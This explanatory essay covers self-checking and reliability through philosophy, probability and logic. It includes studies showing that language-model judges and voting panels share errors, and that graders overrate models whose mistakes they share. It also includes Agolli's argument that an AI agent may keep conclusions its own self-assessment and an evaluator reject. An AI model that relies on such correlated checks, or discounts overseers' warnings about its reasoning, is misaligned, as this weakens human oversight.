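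She should therefore be 75 percent confident in each reading and just over 50 percent confident that all ten were right. That is almost the same as her initial confidence that the gauge was perfect. She can conclude that the gauge has a perfect record only if she treats every reading as certain.

Barnett also rejects the compromise that Roxanne may believe each reading but may not conclude that the gauge works. A broken gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million times. So anyone who accepts that the gauge was right on all ten days can hardly deny that it works.

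Barnett's explanation fits the arithmetic best because it shows where Roxanne becomes more confident than her evidence allows, but it leaves open where her starting probability should come from. She could base it on what she knows about other cars, but someone asking whether perception or reasoning as a whole is reliable has no such outside knowledge.

### Examining induction with induction

Induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, raises the same problem. The main reason to trust it is that it has worked before, but that reason is inductive too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky accepts this and recommends using induction to examine induction anyway. He cites the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's principle that one must always use all the information one has. If people set aside their best methods to avoid circular reasoning, they will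 examine those methods less well.

In his sequel, *My Kind of Reflection*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that he had in mind an AI system that can rewrite its own code. The system would have to decide whether to keep the part that performs induction, and he sees no reason for it to avoid using induction to decide. He distinguishes asking whether induction works, which past results can help answer, from asking why it works, which "because induction works" does not answer. He also warns that consistency does not prove truth, since five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will five copies of an imaginary map.

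Yudkowsky's imaginary minds that expect the future to reverse the past are a good test of his advice, because they can follow it exactly. An ordinary inductive reasoner might use the rule that gave 4/11 for the urn:

probability of success = (past successes + 1) / (past trials + 2)

A counter-inductive reasoner could use the same formula with failures in place of successes. Suppose it and an inductive reasoner have both watched the sun rise on 98 mornings. The inductive reasoner forecast a sunrise every time, while the counter-inductive reasoner forecast darkness. Both had to guess on the first morning. Each now uses its own rule to forecast the next morning and to judge its own method.

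| | Inductive reasoner | Counter-inductive reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sunrise tomorrow | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct forecasts so far | 98 of 98 | 0 of 98 |
| Probability that its next forecast is correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both reasoners expect their method to succeed tomorrow. The second expects this because success seems overdue after 98 failures. Learning about evolution wouldn't change its mind, because if minds like its own had always died out, it would expect the next one to flourish.

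Success, however, would make a learner that expects the less frequent outcome doubt its method. Suppose it watches a coin that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, and makes a forecast only when one side is ahead. It will forecast tails each time and be right. After 49 correct forecasts, its rule gives the next one only a 1 in 51 chance of being correct. Its self-check can therefore fail, but it does so when the rule is working, and the rule would pass the check after a run of wrong forecasts.

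Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his advice would work for every possible mind, and he admits that he hasn't formally distinguished the reflective loops he accepts from the circular logic he rejects. His advice helps a learner that already counts a method's failures against it, as people mostly do, but not one whose flaw is in how it counts those failures.

### Knights, knaves and fools

How much a passed check is worth depends on how likely a flawed source would have been to pass it:

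odds that the source is sound, after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)

A source that checks itself can sometimes provide evidence by this measure, as another of Barnett's examples helps show. Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" A knight says yes, and so does a knave, for whom the correct answer is no. A fool says yes half the time. Suppose Raymond initially thinks all three are equally likely, and the stranger keeps saying yes.

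| | Before asking | After one "yes" | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Knave | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fool | 0.33 | 0.20 | below 0.001 |

After ten answers, Raymond can practically rule out a fool, but he has learned nothing about whether the stranger is a knight or a knave. A single "no" would have shown that the stranger was a fool, because only fools ever give that answer. One failed check can therefore be much more informative than many passes.

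The result also counts against the strictest reading of Bondy's view, because the stranger's answers about himself carried some information. Bondy could fairly reply that a probability of one half is not enough to justify trusting the stranger.

Self-checks are generally better at catching random errors than consistent ones. A bathroom scale that gives five different weights in a minute is obviously faulty, but one that always adds three kilograms gives consistent readings and seems to work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied this idea to eyesight. People would stop trusting their eyes if random errors made them see too many things that contradicted one another, but they might never notice a systematic error. A false foundational belief is usually more like the scale that always adds three kilograms, because it affects a learner's conclusions in the same way every time.

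### Independent checks

Raymond could tell a knight from a knave by asking whether two and two make four, because he knows the answer without depending on the stranger for it. A check is independent of a source if it is no more likely to go wrong when the source is wrong than when the source is right. For example, a dipstick is an independent check on a fuel gauge if the faults that make the needle stick don't affect the dipstick. Bondy notes that drivers normally have other checks too, since the needle should fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. The philosopher David Christensen has proposed a related principle for people judging their own reasoning.

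Most foundational beliefs are more like Roxanne's gauge than like perception as a whole. The genealogist can't check her eyesight without using her senses, but she can check her printed index against the original parish registers. A second printed index might not help, because if its compiler copied from the first, it will contain the same invented entries.

Suppose two inspectors each miss 10 percent of the flaws in a set of machine parts. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1 percent:

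0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But suppose both learned the job from a manual that leaves out one kind of crack, which makes up 8 percent of all flaws. Both inspectors miss every one of those. If each also independently misses about 2.2 percent of the remaining flaws, each still misses 10 percent in total. The share that they both miss is now

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

The second inspector is therefore much less useful than you would expect from his record. Adding eight more inspectors who learned from the same manual would still leave 8 percent of the flaws undetected, whereas ten independent inspectors would together miss only one flaw in ten billion. An employer who tested the inspectors one at a time would find that each one missed 10 percent of the flaws in both cases, so she has to check whether they miss the same ones.

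### How often language models make the same mistakes

Engineers often use one language model to check another, or take a majority vote among several. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

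Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement may arise because a question has one very tempting wrong option, or because the official answer is itself wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible cause of a similar result. In that small comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Sonnet model both failed 14 difficult science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. If the official answer is wrong, the models may not have made a mistake. But if they both chose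 a tempting wrong option, a checker that also chooses it will miss the error, whatever led the models to choose it.

Several researchers have estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first contradicts the second. A hundred people had already judged each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

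9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, which makes their agreement useful evidence, but much weaker than nine independent opinions would provide.

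Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But he estimates that the items' difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

The size of the effect varies by task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models judging the quality of other models' answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from a single model had a correlation of about 0.91, which would make 30 of them equivalent to only 1.1. Asking a second model is therefore only a slightly better check than asking the first one again.

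People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites earlier research that puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but wrong answers often won the vote because the models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

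Choosing models that seem different may not stop them from failing together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They measured shared failure on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, after allowing for tempting wrong options, and 1 means that two models always fail together with the same answer. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions were most similar in meaning scored 0.141, and the least similar pairs scored 0.139, so difference in meaning was almost no help in predicting whether models would fail together.

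Tieman and Markou got better results by compressing two models' answers together, as one would compress a computer file, to measure how many patterns of wording they shared. They corrected for how often each character appeared, so that the measure depended on the order of the characters. The score for shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs that shared the most patterns and 0.086 for those that shared the fewest. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer mistakes.

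## What evidence of one's own unreliability should change

An inspector who learns that his training manual left out a kind of crack has reason to doubt his verdict on the part in his hand, even though he has learned nothing new about the part itself. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning is sound. First-order evidence is about the subject itself, such as the look of the metal. Philosophers disagree about how higher-order evidence should affect a belief based on first-order evidence.

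### A pilot short of oxygen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes the standard case. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and correctly concludes from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

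Aisha's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A colleague on the ground who did the same sums from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer. Yet it seems reckless for her to fly out over the Pacific as if nothing had happened.

Aisha is also worse off than someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. That person loses their reason for thinking the wall is red but can still tell that they responded sensibly to how it looked, whereas Aisha can't tell whether her readings ever supported her conclusion.

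### Giving up the belief

David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz think that Aisha should become much less confident. The best argument for this is that, to stay confident, she would have to reason that the readings show she has enough fuel, that this is the answer she reached, and that the altitude therefore hasn't affected her. Roxanne vindicated her fuel gauge in the same way. By staying confident, Aisha would also underestimate her chance of being wrong. If a hundred pilots in her position all stayed 99 percent sure, about fifty of them would be wrong.

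The main objection, from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, is that Aisha still has her first-order evidence. If the readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, they still do after she looks at the altimeter. So if rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, it now requires her both to believe that she has enough fuel and to suspend judgement. One could add an exception to the rule for people who have reason to doubt themselves, but Aisha might then get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule, which would need another exception. Either the exceptions never end or some rule needs no such exception, in which case it is unclear why the original rule needed one.

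In *Higher Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) argues that when people have evidence of their own unreliability, the most rational response can violate some ideal of good reasoning.

### Rejecting the doubt

Michael Titelbaum draws the opposite conclusion. According to Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), his reason is that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires of them. Aisha's readings do support her conclusion, so she would be making such a mistake if she believed they didn't. On his view, she should therefore keep the conclusion and reject the doubt.

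This view gives people credit for reasoning well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes two people, Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. If each simply becomes 60 percent confident in their own answer, Anton gains nothing from having reasoned better.

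But Ana also thinks she reasoned correctly. If both are told to dismiss the warning when their reasoning was sound, both will dismiss it, and Ana will stay wrong. A person with a false foundational belief is in Ana's position. Titelbaum's answer may be a correct account of what counts as rational, but Ana can't use it to find her mistake.

### Holding both

Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson think that Aisha can be confident that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that belief unjustified. The argument for allowing it is that each belief follows the evidence that bears on it. Weatherson adds that a rule of reasoning still applies to someone who has evidence that she broke it.

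Horowitz objects that an akratic Aisha would have to hold some odd beliefs. If she is sure about the fuel but thinks her evidence points the other way, she must suppose she got lucky. She might even be grateful for the hypoxia, since with a clear head she would have followed the evidence to a false conclusion. And if it is reasonable for her to think this way once, it is reasonable for her to do so on ten flights, count ten correct answers, and conclude that altitude has never impaired her.

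Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that someone who keeps her belief despite such a warning is open to criticism, even if the belief remains justified. The fault is her general tendency to ignore these warnings. They are usually right, so people who ignore them do worse overall than people who heed them. It would be better still to heed only the accurate ones, but that would require sensitivity to errors one had failed to notice, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally manage.

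That concession removes much of the practical disagreement. Lasonen-Aarnio and Christensen still disagree about whether Aisha's belief is justified, but both can say that a pilot does better by habitually taking such warnings seriously. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about words. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that words such as "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so the true answer varies with context. Christensen has also become less opposed to akrasia. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016), he finds that the most promising way of handling higher-order evidence makes akrasia more common than people suppose, and suggests that this might not be bad.

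### Setting the suspect reasoning aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen proposes a principle called Independence for judging how seriously to take a warning that one may be wrong. When a person who believes P decides how much weight to give someone who disagrees, she shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led her to P. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Under Independence, the first can't dismiss the second's answer by reasoning that each share is $43 and so her friend must have made a mistake.

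Thomas Kelly objected that splitting the difference throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim, but one person gives it 0.2 and an equally capable person gives it 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, as though it made no difference who had read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that each has responded properly to the disagreement, but the disagreement is only one piece of evidence. The second person, at 0.5, still hasn't corrected his original mistake.

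The same idea applies to warnings about oneself. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that spoils people's algebra without their noticing but leaves most of their other abilities intact. He has watched recordings of himself on the drug, heatedly defending wrong answers. The next time he takes a pill that may be the drug or a placebo, he should be much less sure of his algebra than usual. He can work this out because he doesn't need algebra to understand the recordings or the design of the trial.

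The more a person must set aside, the less she has left to judge with. The genealogist who doubts her printed index still has the parish registers, the gravestones and her own eyesight. A physician who doubts the theory she trained in is worse off if the theory also determined which symptoms she wrote down and which patients she counted as cured, because most of her case notes then depend on it. A person who doubts her memory as a whole must set aside nearly everything, including her memory of why she began to doubt it. In an interview with the website 3:16 AM, Christensen raises the case of a drug that distorts people's beliefs about everything, and says he doesn't know what the rational response would be.

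Independence also assumes that people know which of their beliefs rest on the suspect one, and often they don't. The physician could set aside too little and judge her training partly by its own standards, or set aside so much that she has no basis for judging it at all.

### "You believe this only because you learned it early"

Upbringing is a common source of self-doubt. A person may realise that she would hold different religious beliefs if she had grown up in another community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Adam Elga, Roger White and Katia Vavova on whether this gives her reason to doubt the beliefs she has. It is hard to say when such a history matters, since people also learned many of their true beliefs early in life.

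Suppose there are ten valleys of equal size, and the children in each learn a different account of how the world began. At most one account is true, so at most a tenth of the people who believe what their valley teaches are right. A woman who learns this, and who has no reason apart from her upbringing to think her own valley is special, should give its account a probability of no more than about 0.1. In this case, the history of her belief is evidence of error, because she knows that the process that gave it to her usually produces false beliefs.

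She also learned as a child that seven eights are fifty-six. If her teacher had told her fifty-four, she would have believed that instead. But teachers in the other nine valleys also teach fifty-six, and she can lay out seven rows of eight pebbles and count them. Having learned it early gives her no reason to doubt it in this case. If it did, she would have to doubt most of what she knows, including her native language and what she learned about how upbringing affects belief, which the argument for doubt itself relies on.

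Learning how a belief was acquired can also remove support for it without providing evidence against it. Suppose the genealogist trusts her index only because her aunt gave it to her, and the aunt chose it for its handsome binding. The gift is then no evidence that the index is accurate. She should trust it as much as she would any unfamiliar index, which may still be a fair amount. She would have evidence of error only if she learned something worse, such as that most indexes of that period were carelessly compiled.

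The hard cases depend on what counts as a reason apart from upbringing. The woman in the valley may know many arguments for its account of the world, but she learned those there too, and some of them may convince only people who already accept the account. Independence requires her to leave those out. On Titelbaum's view, she may keep her belief if her arguments really are good, and her counterpart in the next valley may not keep hers, though each will think her own arguments are the good ones.

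### Why total self-distrust undermines itself

The argument from upbringing works against one group of beliefs at a time, because the person uses her other beliefs to assess that group. If she doubts all her beliefs at once, she has none left to assess them with. For example, if she concludes that all her reasoning is worthless, that includes the reasoning that led her to this conclusion, so she has no grounds for accepting it.

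This shows only that she can't use her reasoning to reach a stable conclusion that all of it is unreliable, not that the reasoning is good. She therefore couldn't discover a flaw this way if it affected everything she thought, though she might discover one that affected only one area.

Christensen's own advice has a smaller version of the problem. Suppose Sam believes that people should lose confidence in a belief when thinkers they respect reject it, and then finds that many philosophers he respects reject this principle. The principle implies that he should lose confidence in it too. But if he then undoes the changes he made because of the principle, he must also undo this loss of confidence, so he believes the principle again.

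Elga exempts the principle from doubt because he thinks a person's most basic methods must come out best when judged by those same methods. But the method of expecting the future to reverse the past would also pass that test. Christensen suggests instead that Sam should keep following the principle while doubting it. That avoids the loop, but it means accepting that akrasia, or holding a belief one considers irrational, is sometimes rational.

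### Believing oneself an anti-expert

A person can be an anti-expert, someone who believes a claim when it is false and doesn't believe it when it is true. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells an example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga. Professor X, a geologist, finds from Professor Z's record that Z's opinions about geology are mostly wrong. She reasonably concludes that Z is an anti-expert, but then discovers that she is Professor Z herself.

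A person can easily believe that a stranger is an anti-expert on some subject, meaning that the stranger's beliefs about it are false, but she can't consistently believe this about herself. Suppose she believes that a certain rock is volcanic and knows that she believes it. If she also believes that she is an anti-expert about this rock, it follows from her beliefs that the rock isn't volcanic, which contradicts her first belief.

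Degrees of belief don't remove the difficulty. If Professor X is 95 percent sure of each of a hundred claims about rocks, by her own probabilities she expects about five of them to be false. She can't also expect fifty to be false, however bad her record is. Dawid's forecaster, who had to be certain of her own long-run calibration, was in a similar position. Egan and Elga conclude that Professor X should change her opinions about geology until she no longer has to regard herself as an anti-expert.

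Roush finds this unsatisfying in *Second Guessing* (2009). Professor X must be able to believe that her present opinions are unreliable before she can change them for that reason. If she can't coherently admit that they are, she seems to have no reason to change them.

Christensen shows that people can sometimes disapprove of their own degrees of belief. Suppose psychologists tell a man that people like him, even those who sincerely deny it, believe there is about a one in ten thousand chance that they are the Messiah. He should think that, even if he does have that much confidence, his chance of being the Messiah is below one in a million, so his degree of belief would be too high. He can think this coherently because he isn't certain what his degree of belief is. Christensen argues that even a perfectly rational person shouldn't be certain of that, since people can be wrong about their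 own beliefs.

### Adjusting confidence to a track record

Roush proposes that people should treat their own confidence as they would the reading of a thermometer, and correct it by how accurate such readings have been. Her rule, which she calls recalibration, is

P(q, given that my confidence in q is n, and that q has probability z when my confidence in it is n) = z

She derives it from the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that a person's confidence in something should match what they take its objective probability to be. Professor X can believe that she is 95 percent sure of a claim and that such claims of hers are true only half the time. Holding both beliefs violates the Principal Principle but not the laws of probability, as long as she is slightly unsure of her own degree of belief. She can therefore update on them, which lowers her confidence in the claim to 50 percent.

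Roush's main example is an eyewitness who is 95 percent sure that John is the murderer and then reads that confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. If the research shows that witnesses who are 95 percent sure are right 70 percent of the time, the eyewitness should become 70 percent sure. If it showed that she was underconfident, she should become more sure.

People rarely know their own accuracy so exactly. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to a pilot who has calculated with 99 percent confidence that she has enough fuel for an extra fifty miles, and who then learns that half the people at her altitude get hypoxia. She is therefore only 50 percent sure that she was calculating reliably. If she wasn't, she has no idea what the true probability is, so she averages over all the possibilities and uses 0.5. Her new confidence should be

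0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

If she thought it 70 percent likely that she was unreliable, her confidence would fall to about 0.65. A pilot who started at 0.7 and had the same even chance of being unreliable would fall only ten points, to 0.6. Aisha should drop further than Roush's pilot, to 0.5, because she knows that pilots at her altitude get the right answer only half the time overall, whether or not they have hypoxia.

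After correcting her confidence to 70 percent, the witness could ask how accurate she is when she is 70 percent sure, correct herself again, and so on. Roush answers that the second correction needs a different record, one for witnesses who started at 95 percent and then corrected themselves to 70. Such records hardly ever exist, so she soon has to stop.

Recalibration gives clearer guidance than the three general answers about Aisha, but it needs an independently scored record, which Roxanne doesn't have. The person also has to choose which past cases to count. The genealogist, for example, could check a hundred of her old entries against wills and gravestones.

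| Where she found the entry | Entries | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parish registers | 80 | 76 |
| Printed index | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 86 |

If she recalibrates to her overall accuracy, she will be 86 percent confident in new entries from the index, although only half of those are right. She would learn much more by separating the two sources, but she would do that only if she already suspected the index or happened to compare them. Recalibration can reduce the harm from a flaw without locating it.

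### When a generally reliable judge is wrong

Agolli's argument about artificial agents centers on the gap between a judge's overall reliability and its reliability in the cases that matter. He imagines an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but it finds no specific error. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning. The agent is akratic because it keeps its conclusion anyway.

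An engineer could make the agent drop every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument about habits supports this design for a learner that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Agolli thinks some artificial agents might be able to tell them apart. An internal signal, such as the agent's confidence, could influence which conclusions the agent keeps even if the self-assessment has no access to that signal.

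He constructs an example in which the evaluator has warned an agent against 1,000 conclusions. The reasoning is defective for 900 of them and sound for the other 100. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each defective one it keeps, and scores nothing for any it drops. Dropping them all scores 0, and keeping them all scores 100 − 900, or −800. But suppose the signal is present for 95 percent of the sound conclusions and only 5 percent of the defective ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and scores +50.

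Agolli then gives the self-assessment information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check that doesn't affect what the agent keeps.

| Agent | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment correctly approves a sound conclusion or rejects a defective one in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would affect only the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. Vetoing all 101 would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is less accurate on these 101 because the agent keeps only conclusions with the signal, most of which are sound.

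The self-assessment's rejections are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are defective, compared with one of the 39 that it approves. Agolli therefore suggests that the agent should check a rejected conclusion before reporting it, but shouldn't automatically drop it.

He contrasts this agent with one that decides a customer paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, even though identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The second agent correctly rejects this conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. The two agents have the same kind of conflict but need opposite repairs. Agolli therefore warns against simply training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because it could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

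The example proves that a veto can do harm, but the result depends heavily on the numbers. If the signal were present for 11 percent of the defective conclusions instead of 5, the agent would keep 99 of them and score −4, so it would do better to drop everything. Dropping everything is also better if keeping a defective conclusion loses more than about 2.1 times what keeping a sound one gains, and a pilot who is wrong about her fuel loses far more than that.

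Agolli also acknowledges that nobody has shown that any existing system fits his description. Some studies suggest that language models contain information about their own errors that they don't report, but those studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. They also haven't shown that a model has a signal of sound reasoning that guides which beliefs it keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to its self-assessment.

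A false foundational belief could also make the agent's confidence a misleading signal. If the agent learned the belief early in training, the same training might have made it most confident in the conclusions that depend on that belief. The agent would then be most confident where it was wrong, and would resist accurate warnings about those conclusions. An engineer would need an independent check to discover this.

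## What the theorems about self-reference and learning prove

Mathematicians have proved exact limits on what a system can establish about itself without outside help. These theorems fall well short of showing that no machine can know whether it is reliable, though popular writers often cite them as proof of this.

### Why a system cannot prove itself consistent

A formal system has axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the counting numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, true or false.

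In 1931, Kurt Gödel gave each sentence and each proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Arithmetic can then express the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from its own axioms. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a system cannot prove this claim about itself if it is consistent, if a program can tell which sentences are its axioms, and if it contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* spells out the last condition:

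- If the system proves A, it also proves that it proves A.
- It proves that if it can prove both "if A then B" and A, it can prove B.
- It proves that if it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to "the system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. But the system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if the system is consistent, it does not prove G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would conclude that it does not prove G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so the system would have proved G, which no consistent system can do.

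A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its own consistency. A sound system cannot prove that sentence about itself.

The theorem matters more for what it implies about other systems. David Hilbert had hoped to prove powerful mathematical theories consistent by using a weaker theory that was less open to doubt. But if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove set theory consistent either. A stronger theory might, but anyone who doubts set theory has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns what a given system can derive. For example, set theory does prove that arithmetic is consistent, which gives people who already trust set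 theory a reason to accept that arithmetic is consistent.

### Why it cannot vouch for its own proofs

A learner that reasons by proof would also like to know that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, under the same conditions, a system that proves

if this system proves A, then A

also proves A itself. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Arithmetic can prove "if arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture. A system that endorsed its proofs of every sentence in this way would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction, because "if the system proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" is another way of claiming consistency.

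*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares Löb's argument to Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim, such as that Santa Claus is real. The paradox uses a sentence S that says "if this sentence is true, Santa is real". Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, and since S is true, Santa is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa is real. But that is what S says, so S is true and Santa is real. Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can define provability, and Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". The paradox relies on the step from a sentence being true to what it says being so. The corresponding step in Löb's proof is that if the claim is provable, it is true. The system has to prove this step, and once it does, the rest of the argument follows.

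Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether the system proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Löb answered with his theorem, which implies that it does.

The theorem worried some AI safety researchers. According to *Löb's Theorem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, it was a major focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from about 2011 to 2016. Suppose a program may replace itself only with a version it has proved safe. If the new version will act on its own proofs, the old version needs some assurance that those proofs lead to true conclusions, but it can't prove this in general if both use the same axioms. It can still check any particular proof the new version produces.

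### Searching for a contradiction

A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and look for a contradiction. It will find one in a finite time if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without ever showing that the axioms are consistent. For any given length, the system can prove that no shorter contradiction exists by checking every candidate, but this soon becomes impractical. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10⁶⁵ strings of 50 symbols, and most proofs are much longer.

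A false belief may also contradict nothing else the learner believes. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If the new theory led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove that the added axiom is false, and so prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is too, even though its added axiom is false.

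Pessimistic arithmetic proves that some number encodes a contradiction in arithmetic. It also proves, by calculation, that 0 doesn't, that 1 doesn't, and so on for any number anyone tries. These results never produce a formal contradiction, because a proof has finitely many steps and can't check every number one by one. A learner who believed the theory could search for the contradiction forever and always suppose that a larger number encoded it.

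The theory proves its own inconsistency, since it includes all the axioms of arithmetic. A learner who trusted this proof would look for a contradiction that doesn't exist and overlook the real flaw, which is a false axiom.

The learner could expose this flaw by assuming that its own theory is consistent, because pessimistic arithmetic proves its own inconsistency. The same assumption doesn't expose every false theory. If set theory is consistent, adding the false axiom "set theory is inconsistent" to arithmetic, and then the claim that the resulting theory is consistent, never leads to a contradiction.

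People reject pessimistic arithmetic because they think Peano's axioms are true of the ordinary counting numbers, and true axioms can't contradict one another. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel pointed out that anyone who sees that a system's axioms are true also knows that the system is consistent, which the system itself can't prove. They can add this consistency claim as an axiom, but the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency either.

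### Where the popular claim overreaches

In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Know When It Shouldn’t Be Trusted?*, Eric Holloway disputes a news report that neural networks can now detect when they are untrustworthy. He says Rice's theorem means that computers can't in general determine any non-trivial property of themselves, and Gödel's second theorem means that they "cannot prove that their proofs are reliable".

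Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

This result follows from Alan Turing's earlier proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program outputs "yes" when given the number 0. To test whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P and then outputs "yes". The new program outputs "yes" exactly when P stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem. That is impossible because, if a program could determine whether any program stops, someone could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

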